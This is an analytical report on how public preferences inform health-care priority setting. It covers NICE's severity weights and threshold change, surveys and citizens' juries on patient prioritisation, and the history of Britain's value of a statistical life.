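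| Severe asthma | 1 | 7.0 | It affects very many people |
| Pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | 4.9 | The drug adds two months; most patients are over 70 |

The most severe condition ranked first, but very few participants chose it for severity alone. Asthma, which was not severe enough to get any extra weight, ranked well above pancreatic cancer.

This is weaker evidence against the modifier than it looks, because the participants were scoring treatments, and a treatment that adds two months also does badly under NICE's formula. Two months at a quality of 0.6 is 0.1 QALY, and a weight of 1.2 only raises that to 0.12. The asthma score is harder to reconcile with the formula, because a treatment's cost per QALY is the same whether it helps a hundred people or a million.

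The facilitators then gave participants the prices. Three of the treatments qualified for the modifier, but it was decisive for only one, Treatment C. If the organisers lettered the treatments in the order NICE lists them, Treatment C was the pancreatic cancer drug, which participants had scored lowest.

### "Higher" or "lower"

Participants found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary. They could not understand how NICE had arrived at 1.2 and 1.7, and some asked why there was no sliding scale. Both complaints were fair, because the budget had fixed only an average and left NICE to choose the rest, and a sliding scale would have removed the jump at 95%.

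Beyond that, NICE reports, they found it very difficult to discuss specific changes except in broad terms, such as whether a number should be higher or lower, and they disagreed about the direction. Supporters of higher weights wanted more treatments for the people in greatest need and stronger incentives for companies to develop them. Opponents expected other patients to lose more care and companies to raise their prices to the new maximum. Lower cut-offs divided the group similarly. A third view was that the number of approvals did not matter, and that NICE should look at how well a treatment works and how many people it helps.

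However, nobody had asked the participants for a number. NICE calls deliberative methods "unsuitable for identifying what specific values would be more appropriate", and the organisers planned the sessions accordingly. They set aside 30 minutes for this topic in the last workshop, where facilitators asked who would support larger weights and who would support letting more conditions qualify. Participants could hardly answer these questions with more than the direction of change they preferred.

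The group came closest to a real trade-off in the third workshop, when facilitators described a more generous modifier that would fund treatments such as the one for sickle cell disease by giving less weight to asthma patients' QALYs. The facilitators invited arguments on both sides but did not press the group to decide, or to say how much less an asthma patient's QALY should count. The dialogue therefore does not show whether people could settle on a weight after spending ten hours on the subject.

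Participants could suggest changes to what the severity weight should cover. They widely and strongly supported giving extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe. Most wanted NICE to consider the strain on carers and on the NHS, but participants disagreed about age and about how many people a condition affects. Most opposed extra weight for conditions that are more common in disadvantaged groups, but a few younger participants from ethnic minorities strongly supported it.

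NICE planned no immediate change in response. Of the 20 participants who filled in a final questionnaire, ten had agreed that their input would make a difference to NICE's decisions about severity, only two of them strongly.

### A survey that did produce weights

The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation in London, had already surveyed the public online about how much priority the severity of a disease should earn. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024) analysed 990 complete responses in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. The ABPI, the drug industry's association, commissioned and paid for the work.

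Part of the survey asked what percentage of future health a 40-year-old would have to lose to be in a "severe" state, and in a "very severe" one. The average answers were 48% and 64%, far below NICE's cut-offs of 85% and 95%. But the answers partly depend on what people take the words to mean, since someone can call the loss of half a person's future health severe without thinking that the NHS should pay extra to treat it.

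The other part was a person trade-off, which comes closer to what NICE needs. Respondents saw two groups of 100 patients, one losing 20% of their future health and the other losing more, and chose which group to treat. Each patient would gain the same amount from treatment. The survey then enlarged the group they had not chosen, up to a maximum of 1,000 patients, until they no longer minded which group was treated. The ratio of the two groups' sizes at that point gave the weight.

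| Share of future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

(The last column uses proportional shortfall only.)

The median levels off at about 1.7, so NICE's top weight is close to what the typical respondent wanted, but respondents reached it at 65% and NICE reaches it at 95%. Hayes and colleagues prefer the medians because a minority gave very large answers, which made the means much higher. Removing the people who always chose the maximum, or who refused to trade at all, made little difference to the results.

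The order of the questions made more difference. In pilot interviews that began with mild conditions, many people reached the 1,000-patient maximum while the illness was only moderately severe. The final survey began with the most severe condition and worked down, so that a respondent's first answer would cap later ones. Hayes and colleagues consider the opposite order "equally valid" and expect it would have produced higher weights, in which case the figure of 1.75 depends partly on the order of the questions.

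The sample was also unusually well educated, with 61% holding a higher-education qualification compared with 34% of the population. Respondents saw undiscounted losses, whereas NICE discounts them. Discounting affects percentages much less than numbers of QALYs, however. In the journal version, Hayes and colleagues call for further research to confirm their interpretation, particularly using questions about older and younger patients.

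A more basic difficulty in turning these weights into policy is that they compare each group with patients who lose only 20% of their future health, and few conditions that reach NICE are that mild. In the 91 decisions from 2022 to 2024, the average loss was 64%, almost exactly where the survey's weights level off. If NICE copied the weights, an average condition would get a weight of about 1.7. That would be closer to raising prices generally than to giving priority to the severely ill.

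Suppose half of NICE's decisions earned a weight of 1.75 and the other half 1.4. The average would be about 1.58, and to bring it back to 1.12, NICE would have to shrink the weights to about 1.24 and 1. The more severe patients' QALYs would still count 1.25 times as much as the others'. A survey of values can provide that ratio, but how high both weights should be depends on the budget. The ABPI's members would benefit much more from the unscaled weights, and this matters more for judging the survey than any suspicion about how the researchers ran it.

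The results of the survey and the dialogue seem to conflict on cut-offs, as NICE acknowledges. Some dialogue participants resisted lowering them because of what other patients would lose. The survey's respondents had not gone through ten hours of discussion, but 61% agreed that spending more on severely ill patients leaves less for others. Neither exercise had people discuss the budget at length and then answer trade-off questions, so it is hard to tell whether deliberation would have lowered the survey's weights.

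NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger stated preference study. Its main phase began in January 2026 and the final report is due by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). NICE wants the study to use a large, representative sample and to record people's reasons as well as their choices. After the dialogue, NICE recommended testing whether the severity weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and how preferences depend on the size and type of the health lost and gained. The results will not be binding. NICE will also consider policy and feasibility, and a costlier modifier would still need the department's agreement.

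### Ministers take over the threshold

NICE's participants had also wanted to discuss the threshold. Several asked why it had not risen with inflation, and some thought a higher limit for everyone would be better than an exception for one treatment in three. NICE noticed that this preference was in tension with their worries about opportunity cost. The organisers told participants that the threshold was too complicated to cover properly and outside the scope of the dialogue.

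On 1 December 2025, ten weeks after the last workshop, the government announced that NICE's cost-effectiveness range would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, its first change in 20 years. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* explains that the rise was part of a trade agreement with the United States. Britain would spend more on medicines, and its pharmaceutical exports would enter the United States free of tariffs for at least three years. According to NICE (2025), the stated aim was to improve conditions for drug companies in the UK.

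The government did not yet have the power to set the threshold, so on 9 December it opened a five-week consultation on changing NICE's regulations. It asked respondents how far the power should extend and whether NICE should still have to consult on changes resulting from that power, but not whether £25,000 to £35,000 was the right range.

NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, argued that the government should decide how much to spend on health because taxes pay for the NHS. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) similarly argues that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. OHE broadly agrees that ministers should decide, because they are elected and can consider goals outside NICE's usual calculations, such as economic growth and attracting research.

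The consultation drew 203 responses: 80 from professionals, 76 from organisations and 47 from other individuals. Of those who gave written reasons on the first question, 40% raised political interference. Others worried about NICE's independence, wanted evidence for any change, or warned that a higher threshold could reduce the population's overall health. The least popular proposal was to drop the duty to consult, which 76% opposed.

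The count of replies is also a poor guide to opinion on whether the ministers' power should be limited to the standard threshold. Of those who replied, 57% disagreed, but for opposing reasons. Many did not want ministers to have the power at all, while others, especially businesses, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, including the discount rate.

The government went ahead, reasoning that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number that was for elected ministers to choose. NICE can still consult on how to carry out a change, and did so in January 2026. The new range took effect in April.

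Ministers have a good claim to decide how much the country spends on medicines. But if they raise the threshold and the NHS budget stays the same, how much care other patients lose is a factual question that an election cannot settle. The OHE asks whether the new range was based on any evidence, and notes that ministers have no transparent procedure for receiving and reviewing evidence before they change the range again. This objection is stronger than the general one about political interference because it applies even if ministers are the right people to decide.

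The power does not cover the severity weights, which remain NICE's responsibility, but the higher threshold increased the cost per QALY that each weight allows. At the top of the new range, a weight of 1.2 allows £42,000 per QALY and a weight of 1.7 allows £59,500. The extra amount allowed for the most severe conditions grew from £21,000 to £24,500 per QALY, although their weight stayed at 1.7.

NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, and it expected the higher range to add three to five medicines or new uses of medicines a year. Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that NICE had rejected two years before, was an early beneficiary. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) attributes its approval in September to both a new deal on the drug and the higher threshold. In November the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients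 a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The patients who will lose out are much harder to count, because NICE does not know which services will be cut back.

NICE's new quality-of-life scores may have the opposite effect. The ABPI warns that they could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve life without extending it. NICE calculates severity from the same kind of scores, so the new values could also move a condition across a severity cut-off.

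In May 2026 a health department representative told NICE's board there were no plans to change the threshold again. The OHE thinks the tariff deal's three-year term could prompt a review. Such a review would fall around the end of 2028, about a year after the severity study is due to report.

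## Citizens' juries whose preferences were measured before and after they deliberated

Neither the NICE dialogue nor the OHE survey could show whether discussion changes the weights people give. Australian researchers tested this on the narrower question of who should go first for bariatric surgery, which helps very heavy people lose weight. Far more Australians wanted the surgery than public hospitals could treat. The researchers gave jurors the same trade-off questions before and after a citizens' jury. NICE was one of the project's partners.

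### Two juries and 18 choices

One jury met in Brisbane, Queensland, for three days and the other in Adelaide, South Australia, for one day. In Brisbane the researchers wrote to 2,000 people drawn at random from the electoral roll, and 17 of them completed the jury. In Adelaide they advertised in newspapers and doctors' surgeries and recruited 12 people. The witnesses included surgeons, dietitians and psychologists, as well as people who had had the operation or were waiting for it. The jurors then recommended criteria for deciding who should have surgery first.

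The jurors completed a discrete choice experiment shortly before the jury and again as it ended. In each of its 18 questions, they chose which of two imaginary patients should have priority. A control group of 21 people, mostly volunteers who had not been given a place on the Brisbane jury, answered the same questions twice, about a week apart, without attending a jury. Another 1,994 people answered them once, online.

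The project's protocol, set out in *Engaging the public in healthcare decision-making* (Scuffham, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2014), also included a third round about a month after the jury. That would have shown whether any change lasted, but the team's comparison of jurors and controls covers only the first two.

### How choices became points

The online survey produced the most precise weights. Whitty, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritising patients for bariatric surgery*, fitted a statistical model to its 35,892 choices. The model gave each feature of a patient a coefficient, which shows how strongly that feature attracted people's choices. To put the coefficients on a common scale, the researchers divided them by the coefficient for one extra percentage point in the patient's chance of keeping the weight off. For very severe obesity compared with ordinary obesity, the calculation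 was

(0.28751 − (−0.30626)) ÷ 0.01530 = 38.81.

On average, then, respondents would give equal priority to a very severely obese patient and an obese patient whose chance of success was about 39 percentage points higher. The other weights were calculated by the same division.

| Feature of the patient | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Has kept to a healthy lifestyle plan | 79.81 |
| Very severe obesity (body mass index of 50 or more) | 38.81 |
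| Already has an illness related to obesity | 26.80 |
| Severe obesity (body mass index of 40 to 50) | 21.24 |
| Family history of obesity | 10.66 |
| Aged 35 rather than 20 | 3.84 |
| Aged 50 rather than 20 | 3.62 |
| Each month on the waiting list after the first six | 2.03 |
| Each percentage point above a 30% chance of keeping the weight off | 1.00 |

A hospital could add up these points for each patient. One of the study's imaginary patients is very severely obese, has a related illness, has waited 12 months and has a 40% chance of success. This patient scores 87.79 points. Another is equally obese and has the same illness, but has waited six months, has a 50% chance of success and has kept to a lifestyle plan. The second patient scores 165.42 with the plan and would score 85.61 without it, slightly less than the first, so their order depends on how much the plan counts.

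The weight of 80 is an extrapolation. The survey offered chances of success between 30% and 70%, so the largest gap respondents saw was worth 40 points. The model reaches 80 by assuming that each further percentage point would be worth as much as those within that range. A safer conclusion is that no difference in success rates in the survey was large enough to outweigh the lifestyle plan.

It is also unclear why respondents cared so much about the plan. Whitty, Ratcliffe and colleagues point out that surgery tends to fail if patients do not change their habits, which would be a practical reason for the preference. But each question already stated the patient's chance of success, so the 80 points are separate from the weight respondents gave to that chance. Respondents may have distrusted the stated chance, or thought that patients who had made an effort deserved the operation more.

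Respondents also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In a further analysis, one group cared a great deal about the lifestyle plan and another hardly at all. Overweight respondents were more likely to want age to count, but some favoured 20-year-olds and others 50-year-olds.

### What changed after the juries

The jurors' priorities barely moved. The lifestyle plan came first both times, and the next two criteria changed places.

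| Group | Top three criteria before | Top three criteria after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurors | Lifestyle plan, very severe obesity, related illness | Lifestyle plan, related illness, very severe obesity |
| Controls | Lifestyle plan, related illness, very severe obesity | Lifestyle plan, very severe obesity, related illness |

Before the jury, the jurors ranked the three criteria in the same order as the online sample. They swapped two of them after hearing from doctors about diabetes and other complications, while the controls, who heard no witnesses, made the opposite swap. If only the jurors had answered twice, their swap would look like an effect of the doctors' testimony.

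Individual answers changed more than this suggests. On average, jurors changed their answers to 5.5 of the 18 questions, while controls changed 3.6, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Taking part in the jury probably led some people to change their choices, but these changes did not produce a new order of criteria.

It is unclear whether the jurors became more consistent. Their weights spread further apart after the jury, which in this kind of model usually means people are choosing less randomly. But when the survey repeated one question with the two patients reversed, only 61% of jurors gave matching answers after the jury, compared with 90% of controls. The researchers suggest that jurors may have come to see the choices as more finely balanced, or may have been tired, since they filled in the second survey straight after the jury.

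The juries' spoken recommendations were similar to the survey's results. Both juries named commitment to a healthy lifestyle, a body mass index above 35 and related illness as criteria, but in different orders. Brisbane's jurors also reluctantly accepted age as a temporary criterion for managing the first rush of patients, and wanted it reviewed after five years. The two juries differed from each other about as much as they differed from the survey.

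### What 28 jurors can show

The researchers concluded that information and deliberation had little effect on which criteria people thought relevant and perhaps a small effect on the criteria's relative importance. *Systematic literature review on biopsychosocial factors in the surgical waiting list* repeated this conclusion in 2026. The first half is well supported, but the second half is based on data from very few people.

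The margin of error on a weight shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so with 28 people it is roughly √(1,994 ÷ 28) = 8.4 times as wide as with 1,994. The online survey put the weight for very severe obesity at 38.81, give or take 2.4. If jurors chose in the same way, their estimate could fall anywhere from about 18 to 59, and their estimate for related illness anywhere from about 14 to 40. These ranges overlap so much that the two criteria could easily swap ranks by chance. The jury could also have raised or lowered a weight by a third without anyone being able to tell.

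The researchers would have needed about 460 jurors, or 23 juries of 20, to estimate the weight for very severe obesity to within 5 points. The usual minimum of 20 respondents is enough to produce estimates but not to detect modest changes in them. The researchers acknowledged that their samples were too small to test for differences between groups and called their comparison descriptive.

People were not randomly allocated to groups either, and more of the jurors were overweight. The jurors had also filled in a survey listing seven criteria just before they met. This may have prompted them to think of those criteria, which would partly explain why the juries agreed with the survey.

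In 2014 Whitty and colleagues expected a jury combined with a choice experiment to yield much richer information than either alone. After trying it, they concluded that the combination offered little more insight than one method. This is a fair reading of the ranks, but the study was too small to detect much more in the weights, even if there was more to find.

According to *Prioritising patients for publicly funded bariatric surgery in Queensland, Australia*, the state took the public's views into account when it set up its programme, but the jury and survey results were "insufficient for prioritising patients". Although the public's weights were available to two decimal places, one reason the survey could not be used to rank patients is that respondents were told to assume that all the patients had an equal clinical need for surgery, which a clinic cannot assume. A group of surgeons, other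 clinicians, a health economist and officials reviewed the evidence and decided the ranking, which is based on how much patients are likely to benefit.

### Ratings stay put while rankings and choices move

Canadian researchers measured preferences differently in two earlier juries. In *Assessing the impact of deliberative processes on the views of participants*, jurors filled in the same questionnaire before the jury, straight after it and six weeks later. It asked about four characteristics of groups of patients competing for treatment: age, current health, how long they would live without treatment and how much health they would gain from it. Jurors rated the importance of each characteristic, ranked the four, and chose between groups of patients.

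The ratings did not change significantly. The rankings of two characteristics changed in one of the two juries. Answers to several choice questions changed significantly in both juries, and fewer changed over the following six weeks, which suggests that jurors kept their new views.

This makes sense, because a juror can call all four characteristics "very important" both before and after the jury while changing their mind about which patients to treat. The choices matter most for setting a weight, and those were the answers that changed. But these juries had no control group, and the Australian controls changed some of their answers without attending a jury. The group was also too small for the lack of significant change over six weeks to prove much.

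*Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* (Stafinski, Street and colleagues, 2022) describes an Alberta jury on drugs for very rare diseases, where the same pattern appeared more sharply. Such drugs are usually very expensive, and too few patients have the diseases for large trials. The researchers sent 3,000 letters, received 123 replies and chose 16 jurors to match the province's population. The jury met for two and a half days.

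Most jurors rated all four criteria in the questionnaire between moderately and very important, both before and after they deliberated, but their rankings of the criteria changed. Most ranked the number of patients affected as the most important criterion beforehand and as the least important afterwards. The patients' initial state of health rose in the rankings.

In one exercise, jurors compared two groups of patients, described by factors such as life expectancy, pain and physical functioning, and agreed which to treat. The facilitators then revealed that the chosen group had 100 patients and the other had 10,000. Jurors were willing to stay with the 100 if the gains were large enough and they felt "okay" about the condition the 10,000 would be left in.

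No formula NICE uses would come close to this. Even with NICE's top severity weight of 1.7, if both treatments cost the same in total, each of the 100 patients would have to gain about 59 times as much health as each of the 10,000 for the two groups to tie. Either the jurors cared about severity far more than the people in the OHE's survey, whose typical weight was about 1.75, or they were not adding up health across patients at all.

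The exercise may exaggerate their willingness, though. The jurors learned the numbers after they had debated and made a choice, and people do not like to reverse a decision they have just defended. The witnesses could also have influenced them. They included a doctor who treats rare diseases, a patient, a patient's parent and someone from a drug company, while only the former health officials were likely to argue for everyone else's care. The jurors were more willing to fund small groups in the final questionnaire, but they had heard the same witnesses by then.

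### The points system that jurors dropped

In Alberta, the jurors themselves tried to make a formula. All three discussion groups started to award points when faced with 29 pairs of treatments that brought small, medium or large benefits to patients, carers and society. They soon gave up because they kept preferring the option with fewer points. When the choices became harder, they considered a points system again but did not stick to it, and one juror spoke of "going with the gut feeling".

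Stafinski and colleagues conclude that decisions on these drugs cannot be "formulaic", but the exercise only partly supports this. The jurors were willing to give up a larger benefit to carers or society for a smaller one to patients, so a system that counted all three equally could not have matched their choices. A system that gave patients' benefits more weight might have matched them quite well. The study reports the jurors' reasons and rankings, but no weights calculated from the 29 choices, so it did not test this.

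Groups also gave identical answers whenever a question was repeated. Stafinski and colleagues take this as proof that the exercises were reliable and valid. This consistency is good evidence of reliability, and some evidence against the idea that the choices followed no rule. But it cannot establish validity, because a group can give the same answer twice to a question that fails to capture what the group cares about.

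When the researchers asked directly about prices, the jurors did set limits. They considered eight new treatments that were slightly better than existing ones, and the facilitators raised the price of each until the jurors refused to pay. For five treatments, the jurors would pay between 25% and 75% more than for the existing treatment. For a sixth, which gave dying patients somewhat more time and a better quality of life, they would pay more than double. They would pay nothing extra to replace ten pills with one, six times a day, or for a test that predicts a disease that can't be treated until symptoms appear.

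The jurors set these limits by reasoning that, at double the price, the same money would treat half as many people. Jurors who had ranked the number of patients last still used it to decide what a small improvement was worth. Through discussion, 16 people reached numbers that a negotiator could use, which NICE's Citizens Council never had the chance to do. But the numbers apply only to particular treatments and give no general price for a QALY.

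### Where the Alberta jury and the surveys part ways

Stafinski and colleagues report that an earlier national survey found Canadians unwilling to fund a drug for a rare disease at the expense of patients with a common one. They think the jury reached a different result because its members learned about the diseases and considered the consequences for both groups. The witnesses and the order of the questions could also explain the difference, and 16 Albertans are a small group to compare with a national sample.

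The surveys are also weak, because nobody asks respondents to resolve conflicting answers. *Engaging the Canadian public on reimbursement decision-making for drugs for rare diseases* reports a survey of 1,631 people. In it, 73% agreed with funding these drugs if their cost-effectiveness justified the expense, and about half agreed with paying for them regardless of how well they work, so at least 20% or so must have agreed with both. A facilitator would have asked those people which they meant.

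### The Dutch Citizen Forum of 2017

Participants in the Netherlands had more time than any of these juries. Twenty-four people spent three weekends in autumn 2017 discussing what the public health insurance scheme should cover. They worked through eight cases, including dental braces, heartburn, Alzheimer's disease and a very rare blood and kidney disease, and listed arguments for and against coverage in each. They also questioned an ethicist, a health economist and a former member of the committee that advises the health minister on coverage.

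Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*, used Q methodology to map participants' views before and after they deliberated. Each person sorts a set of statements by how much they agree with them, and a statistical analysis groups people who sorted them similarly. This method describes a few shared viewpoints but does not produce a weight for any criterion.

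Participants expressed three viewpoints before the forum and three afterwards. People who held the first viewpoint before the forum believed that access to care is a right and should depend only on patients' needs. Those who held it afterwards were less hostile to setting priorities and took more account of costs. Support for out-of-pocket payments grew stronger in the second viewpoint. The third viewpoint was new after the forum, and its holders emphasised cost-effectiveness and wanted patients' characteristics, such as age, to count. Support for equal access, and for giving priority by need and by health gain, changed little. Reckers-Droog and colleagues describe the views before and after as "to a large extent similar".

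Interviews with eight of the participants make the change sound bigger. Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, found that several had complained beforehand that the government did not pay for all basic care. By the end, all eight thought it was unable to. Some had initially thought it wrong to consider cost when a life was at risk. Most still wanted life-saving treatment covered after deliberating, but they accepted that money was limited. Two endorsed using the cost per QALY, with a higher limit for patients in greater medical need. This is the principle behind a severity weight, though neither suggested how much higher the limit should be.

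The two accounts are compatible, because people can keep the same values (need, equal access, health gain) and reach different conclusions once they believe the budget is fixed. Participants in NICE's dialogue on severity responded in much the same way when they learned that new treatments come with no extra funding.

Not every change was an obvious improvement. After the forum, four of the eight interviewees said that paying for a treatment was justified if there was evidence that it worked, or if a doctor or patient believed it might. One said that other participants' personal stories had led to this view. An economist would call this change a step backwards. It also shows that "informed" preferences reflect whatever people hear during the discussion, including moving stories from other participants.

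### Whether a survey is enough

The Australian result gives a health authority good reason to run a large online survey instead of a series of juries, if the juries would arrive at much the same criteria. The survey costs less, represents the country better and gives a margin of error for each weight.

Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, 60 patients from two English general practices met twice in small groups, two weeks apart. About half initially wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority, but many no longer did after the discussions. The study concludes that people's views are "systematically different" once they have discussed the issues.

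Yet the Australian jurors kept the lifestyle plan at the top of their list, although it too rewards good behaviour. The English patients were judging people for habits that may have caused an illness, whereas the Australian jurors were judging whether a patient had prepared for an operation whose success depends on later habits. Talking may weaken the urge to blame people without changing the view that help should go where it will be used well, but neither study tested this explanation.

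How much deliberation changes people's preferences depends on the subject. *Does deliberation make a difference?*, an early Canadian experiment with a control group, found that meeting face to face changed how people ranked health concerns such as teenage pregnancy and mental illness, but not how they ranked the broader causes of good and bad health. Learning a fact changes preferences much more. In *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, all the men on an Italian jury favoured the screening test before the meeting, but only 12% did after two days of evidence.

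This helps to explain why the Australian weights changed so little. Every question in a choice experiment includes the relevant facts, such as how ill each patient is, how long they have waited and how likely the surgery is to work, so witnesses have few mistaken beliefs left to correct. The Italian jurors began with an opinion about a test whose drawbacks they probably did not know. A health authority can therefore rely on a survey with more confidence when it wants weights for familiar features of patients than when it wants to know whether to fund a programme.

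Juries provide both information and discussion, and a survey can provide the information without a jury. Researchers questioned three juries on wind farms at four points and found that opinions consistently moved most during the information stage. But discussion does seem to add something. In an American trial with 76 groups, *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input Healthcare* (2015) compared 961 people who deliberated with 377 who only received reading materials. Deliberation increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, particularly towards the use of medical evidence. The trial's size makes it far stronger than any before-and-after comparison of a single jury, but it did not measure weights.

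Defenders of juries also appeal to legitimacy. Despite its own findings, the Australian team thought the public might trust a jury's advice more than an uninformed survey, because people like them had examined the issue in depth. None of these studies asked the wider public whether it trusts juries more. The nearest evidence is from the Dutch interviews, where four of the eight participants said after the forum that online surveys were insufficient because they lack critical discussion. These participants had just spent three weekends in discussion, so they were likely to think well of it. Five of the eight also wanted the government to explain how it had considered citizens' arguments, and a jury would not meet that demand if the government never responded to its advice.

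The reasons that juries give are easier to defend as a benefit, because officials can use them. The Australian survey reports that the lifestyle plan is worth 80 points but doesn't explain why, which a jury could have done in an afternoon. A hospital needs that explanation to decide whether to use the weight. If people favour the plan because it predicts success, the hospital should replace it with a better predictor. If they favour it as a reward for effort, the hospital has to consider patients who were too ill or too poor to follow a plan.

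Interviews can also reveal people's reasons, at lower cost. *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* (Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog, July 2026) reports a Dutch study in which people talked through their thinking about who should get scarce surgery. This method shows how an individual reasons, but no other participant is there to disagree.

Some questions are also poorly suited to a jury. *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service* describes a jury that South Korea's national health insurer convened on an agenda the government had chosen. According to the study, the questions were too specific and made jurors think more about technical details than about values.

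The Australian researchers proposed dividing the work between a jury and a survey. The jury would first decide which criteria belong in the survey, which would then be shorter and need fewer respondents. A large representative sample would supply the weights. The jury would then reconvene, look at what those weights imply for actual patients and make the final recommendation. In the bariatric case, the jurors could have used that last meeting to compare the two imaginary patients with 88 and 165 points and consider whether a lifestyle plan should decide which of them waits.

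## How governments set the money value of preventing a death

The Australian researchers wanted to set weights using both a jury and a survey. British officials had tried something similar in the 1990s, when they needed a new value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of small risk reductions that together prevent one death. Members of the public discussed safety in small groups and then answered the valuation questions individually. No government seems to have asked a citizens' jury to set the figure. The public has influenced it mainly through surveys, and the British results varied so widely that officials had to choose among them.

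### From lost output to willingness to pay

Britain's first official figures were set without involving the public. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how an economist named Reynolds put the cost of a road death at £2,000 in 1952 prices. Reynolds added up lost output, property damage, and medical and administrative costs, but left out grief and suffering on the grounds that economists were not competent to price them. Reynolds also subtracted what the victim would have consumed, so the death of a retired person could look like a gain to the country.

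Dawson, who updated the figures for the government's Road Research Laboratory, added £5,000 in 1967 for pain, grief and suffering, so that everyone's survival would have a positive value. In 1971 Dawson stopped subtracting what the victim would have consumed. By then the figure was £16,750, more than four times Reynolds's figure after adjusting for inflation.

By then several economists had objected to this approach. They argued that people want safety because they don't want to die, not to protect national output, so the figure should reflect what people would give up for a little more safety. A government committee agreed in 1977. Michael Jones-Lee, who had worked on the idea since the late 1960s, then helped to persuade the Department of Transport to ask the public what they would give up.

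### The 1982 survey and the £500,000 figure

Interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,103 people. In one question, respondents said how much they would pay for a car safety feature that lowered their yearly risk of dying on the road, which was then 10 in 100,000. They answered for a small reduction and for a larger one. The average payments below are each mean value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplied by the size of the risk reduction.

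| Reduction in yearly risk | Average payment | Mean VSL | Median VSL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 in 100,000 | £44 | £2.21 million | £770,000 |
| 5 in 100,000 | £61 | £1.21 million | £500,000 |

The larger reduction prevents 2.5 times as many deaths, but people would pay only about 1.4 times as much for it. More than a third of the sample gave the same non-zero amount for both.

Economists call this scope insensitivity, and it is a serious problem for a VSL. Suppose someone would pay £50 for any safety device because that seems a reasonable price. If a researcher asks about a device that reduces the risk of death by 5 in 100,000, the VSL is £1 million. For a reduction of 2 in 100,000 it is £2.5 million, and for 1 in 100,000 it is £5 million. The respondent's view is the same each time, so the researcher has in effect chosen the VSL by choosing the size of the reduction.

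For risks this small, theory predicts that payments should rise almost in proportion to the benefit. *Annexe 4* (2020), part of a literature review published by the British government, reports that many later studies found they do not. Some respondents in 1982 also struggled with the probabilities. When offered a choice between lowering one risk from 2 to 1 in 100,000 and lowering another from 20 to 15 in 100,000, 47% chose the first, which provides a fifth of the benefit.

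Still, every version of the question produced a figure far above the department's, which was about £140,000 in 1982 prices. Some members of the steering group distrusted the survey, and the department could not agree on a number. In 1987 it asked one of its economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence.

Dalvi accepted that the survey's median answers implied a value of about £890,000 in 1985 prices, including an allowance for lost output and other costs. He recommended £500,000, mainly because the higher figure would have changed the balance between safety and faster journeys in the department's road planning. In March 1987 the department had raised its existing figure from £180,330 to £252,500, solely to keep pace with a higher official value for leisure time. It adopted £500,000 in 1988.

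The survey was therefore good evidence that the old figure was too low, and the department used it that way. The size of the increase came from a judgement about how much disruption to road planning was acceptable, a question the 1,103 respondents had not considered.

### Group discussion before the valuation questions

The problem was even plainer in a 1991 survey that asked one group of 414 people what they would pay to reduce their risk of various injuries and of death. They would pay only about 20% more for three times the reduction in their risk of an injury that causes some permanent disability. Their average answers implied a value of £760,000 for preventing a minor injury, with full recovery in a few months, and £4.25 million for preventing a death. Preventing six such injuries would then be worth more than preventing a death, which Jones-Lee and Spackman call "simply not credible".

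Perhaps people needed more time and help. In a 1989 book, Jones-Lee had suggested that, ideally, representative panels would give valuations only after a period of instruction and discussion. In 1995 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and three government departments paid for research that came close to this. Participants first met in groups of five or six to discuss safety and learn the main concepts. Each then had an individual interview. Afterwards they met again in small groups to comment on the pattern of everyone's answers.

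In *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, Beattie, Covey and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for safety improvements. The answers showed "extensive and persistent insensitivity" to the size of the improvement, even though participants had ample opportunity to revise them. The answers also depended on the order of the questions, and participants often offered as much for one part of a package of improvements as for the whole package.

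The researchers then removed the small probabilities by asking what a household would pay for a local improvement that would prevent a stated number of deaths and injuries. This made the insensitivity somewhat worse, so difficulty with fractions such as 2 in 100,000 cannot be the whole explanation. People may have no settled price for safety, in which case there is little for discussion to reveal.

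This is the most direct evidence on whether discussion can fix the problems with VSL surveys, and it is discouraging. It is weaker evidence about citizens' juries, because the groups met to prepare people for individual interviews and did not have to agree on a figure or defend one to a decision-maker. No comparison group skipped the discussion, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

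### How the chained method works

In 1997 the researchers switched to a two-step "chained" method, which used a non-fatal injury to link money to the risk of death instead of asking people to trade one directly against the other. The injury meant two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, then a gradual recovery, complete after 18 months. They interviewed 167 people face to face in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor.

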